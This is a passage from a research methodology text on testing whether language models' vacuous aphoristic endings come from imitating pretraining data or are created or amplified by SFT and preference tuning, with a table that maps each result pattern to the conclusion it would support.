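Before generating any text, researchers should write down what difference in rates would be small enough to count as no change. A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that two rates are equal. With 200 texts per model, for example, a test would usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%. Researchers should also analyze the two kinds of prompt separately, because tuning might add aphorisms to emails without changing sermons.

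A habit that first appears after SFT may come from the models that wrote the SFT examples, so researchers should repeat SFT on human-written answers to the same requests. If a penalty reduced vacuous endings, that alone wouldn't show that preference tuning had caused them. Evidence that it had would be an increase in vacuous endings under ordinary DPO that the penalty prevents but the control pairs do not.

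| Pattern | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Base models match the human rate on both kinds of prompt, and no later stage changes it | Imitation |
| The two base models differ, and the difference survives every swap of instruction data | Imitation, unless one base model learned more from chatbot text |
| Base models write almost no vacuous endings and give them very low probabilities, but the rate jumps after the same stage in both | Creation at that stage |
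| The jump comes after SFT on examples by other models, but not after SFT on human answers | Creation by post-training, possibly in the models that wrote the examples |
| Base models write some vacuous endings in sermons, DPO makes them common in sermons and emails, and the penalty prevents the rise | Amplification by preference tuning |
| One instruction dataset raises the rate in one pretrained model but not in the other | Amplification by SFT of something that one model learned in pretraining |
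| The rate falls after post-training in every format | Suppression by this training recipe, against both creation and amplification |
| Ordinary DPO leaves the rate unchanged, and the penalty lowers it | A possible remedy, with no evidence that preference tuning causes the habit |
| DPO raises the rate equally with and without the penalty | Open, because the penalty may not have worked |
| Recent base models write many vacuous endings, and an older one writes few | Open, because the cause could be contamination or simply better writing |
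| The direction of the change depends on the format, the sampling settings or the treatment of incoherent texts | Open, because elicitation matters as much as training |
| No change is significant, but the margins of error allow for a doubling | Open until researchers collect more texts or training runs |
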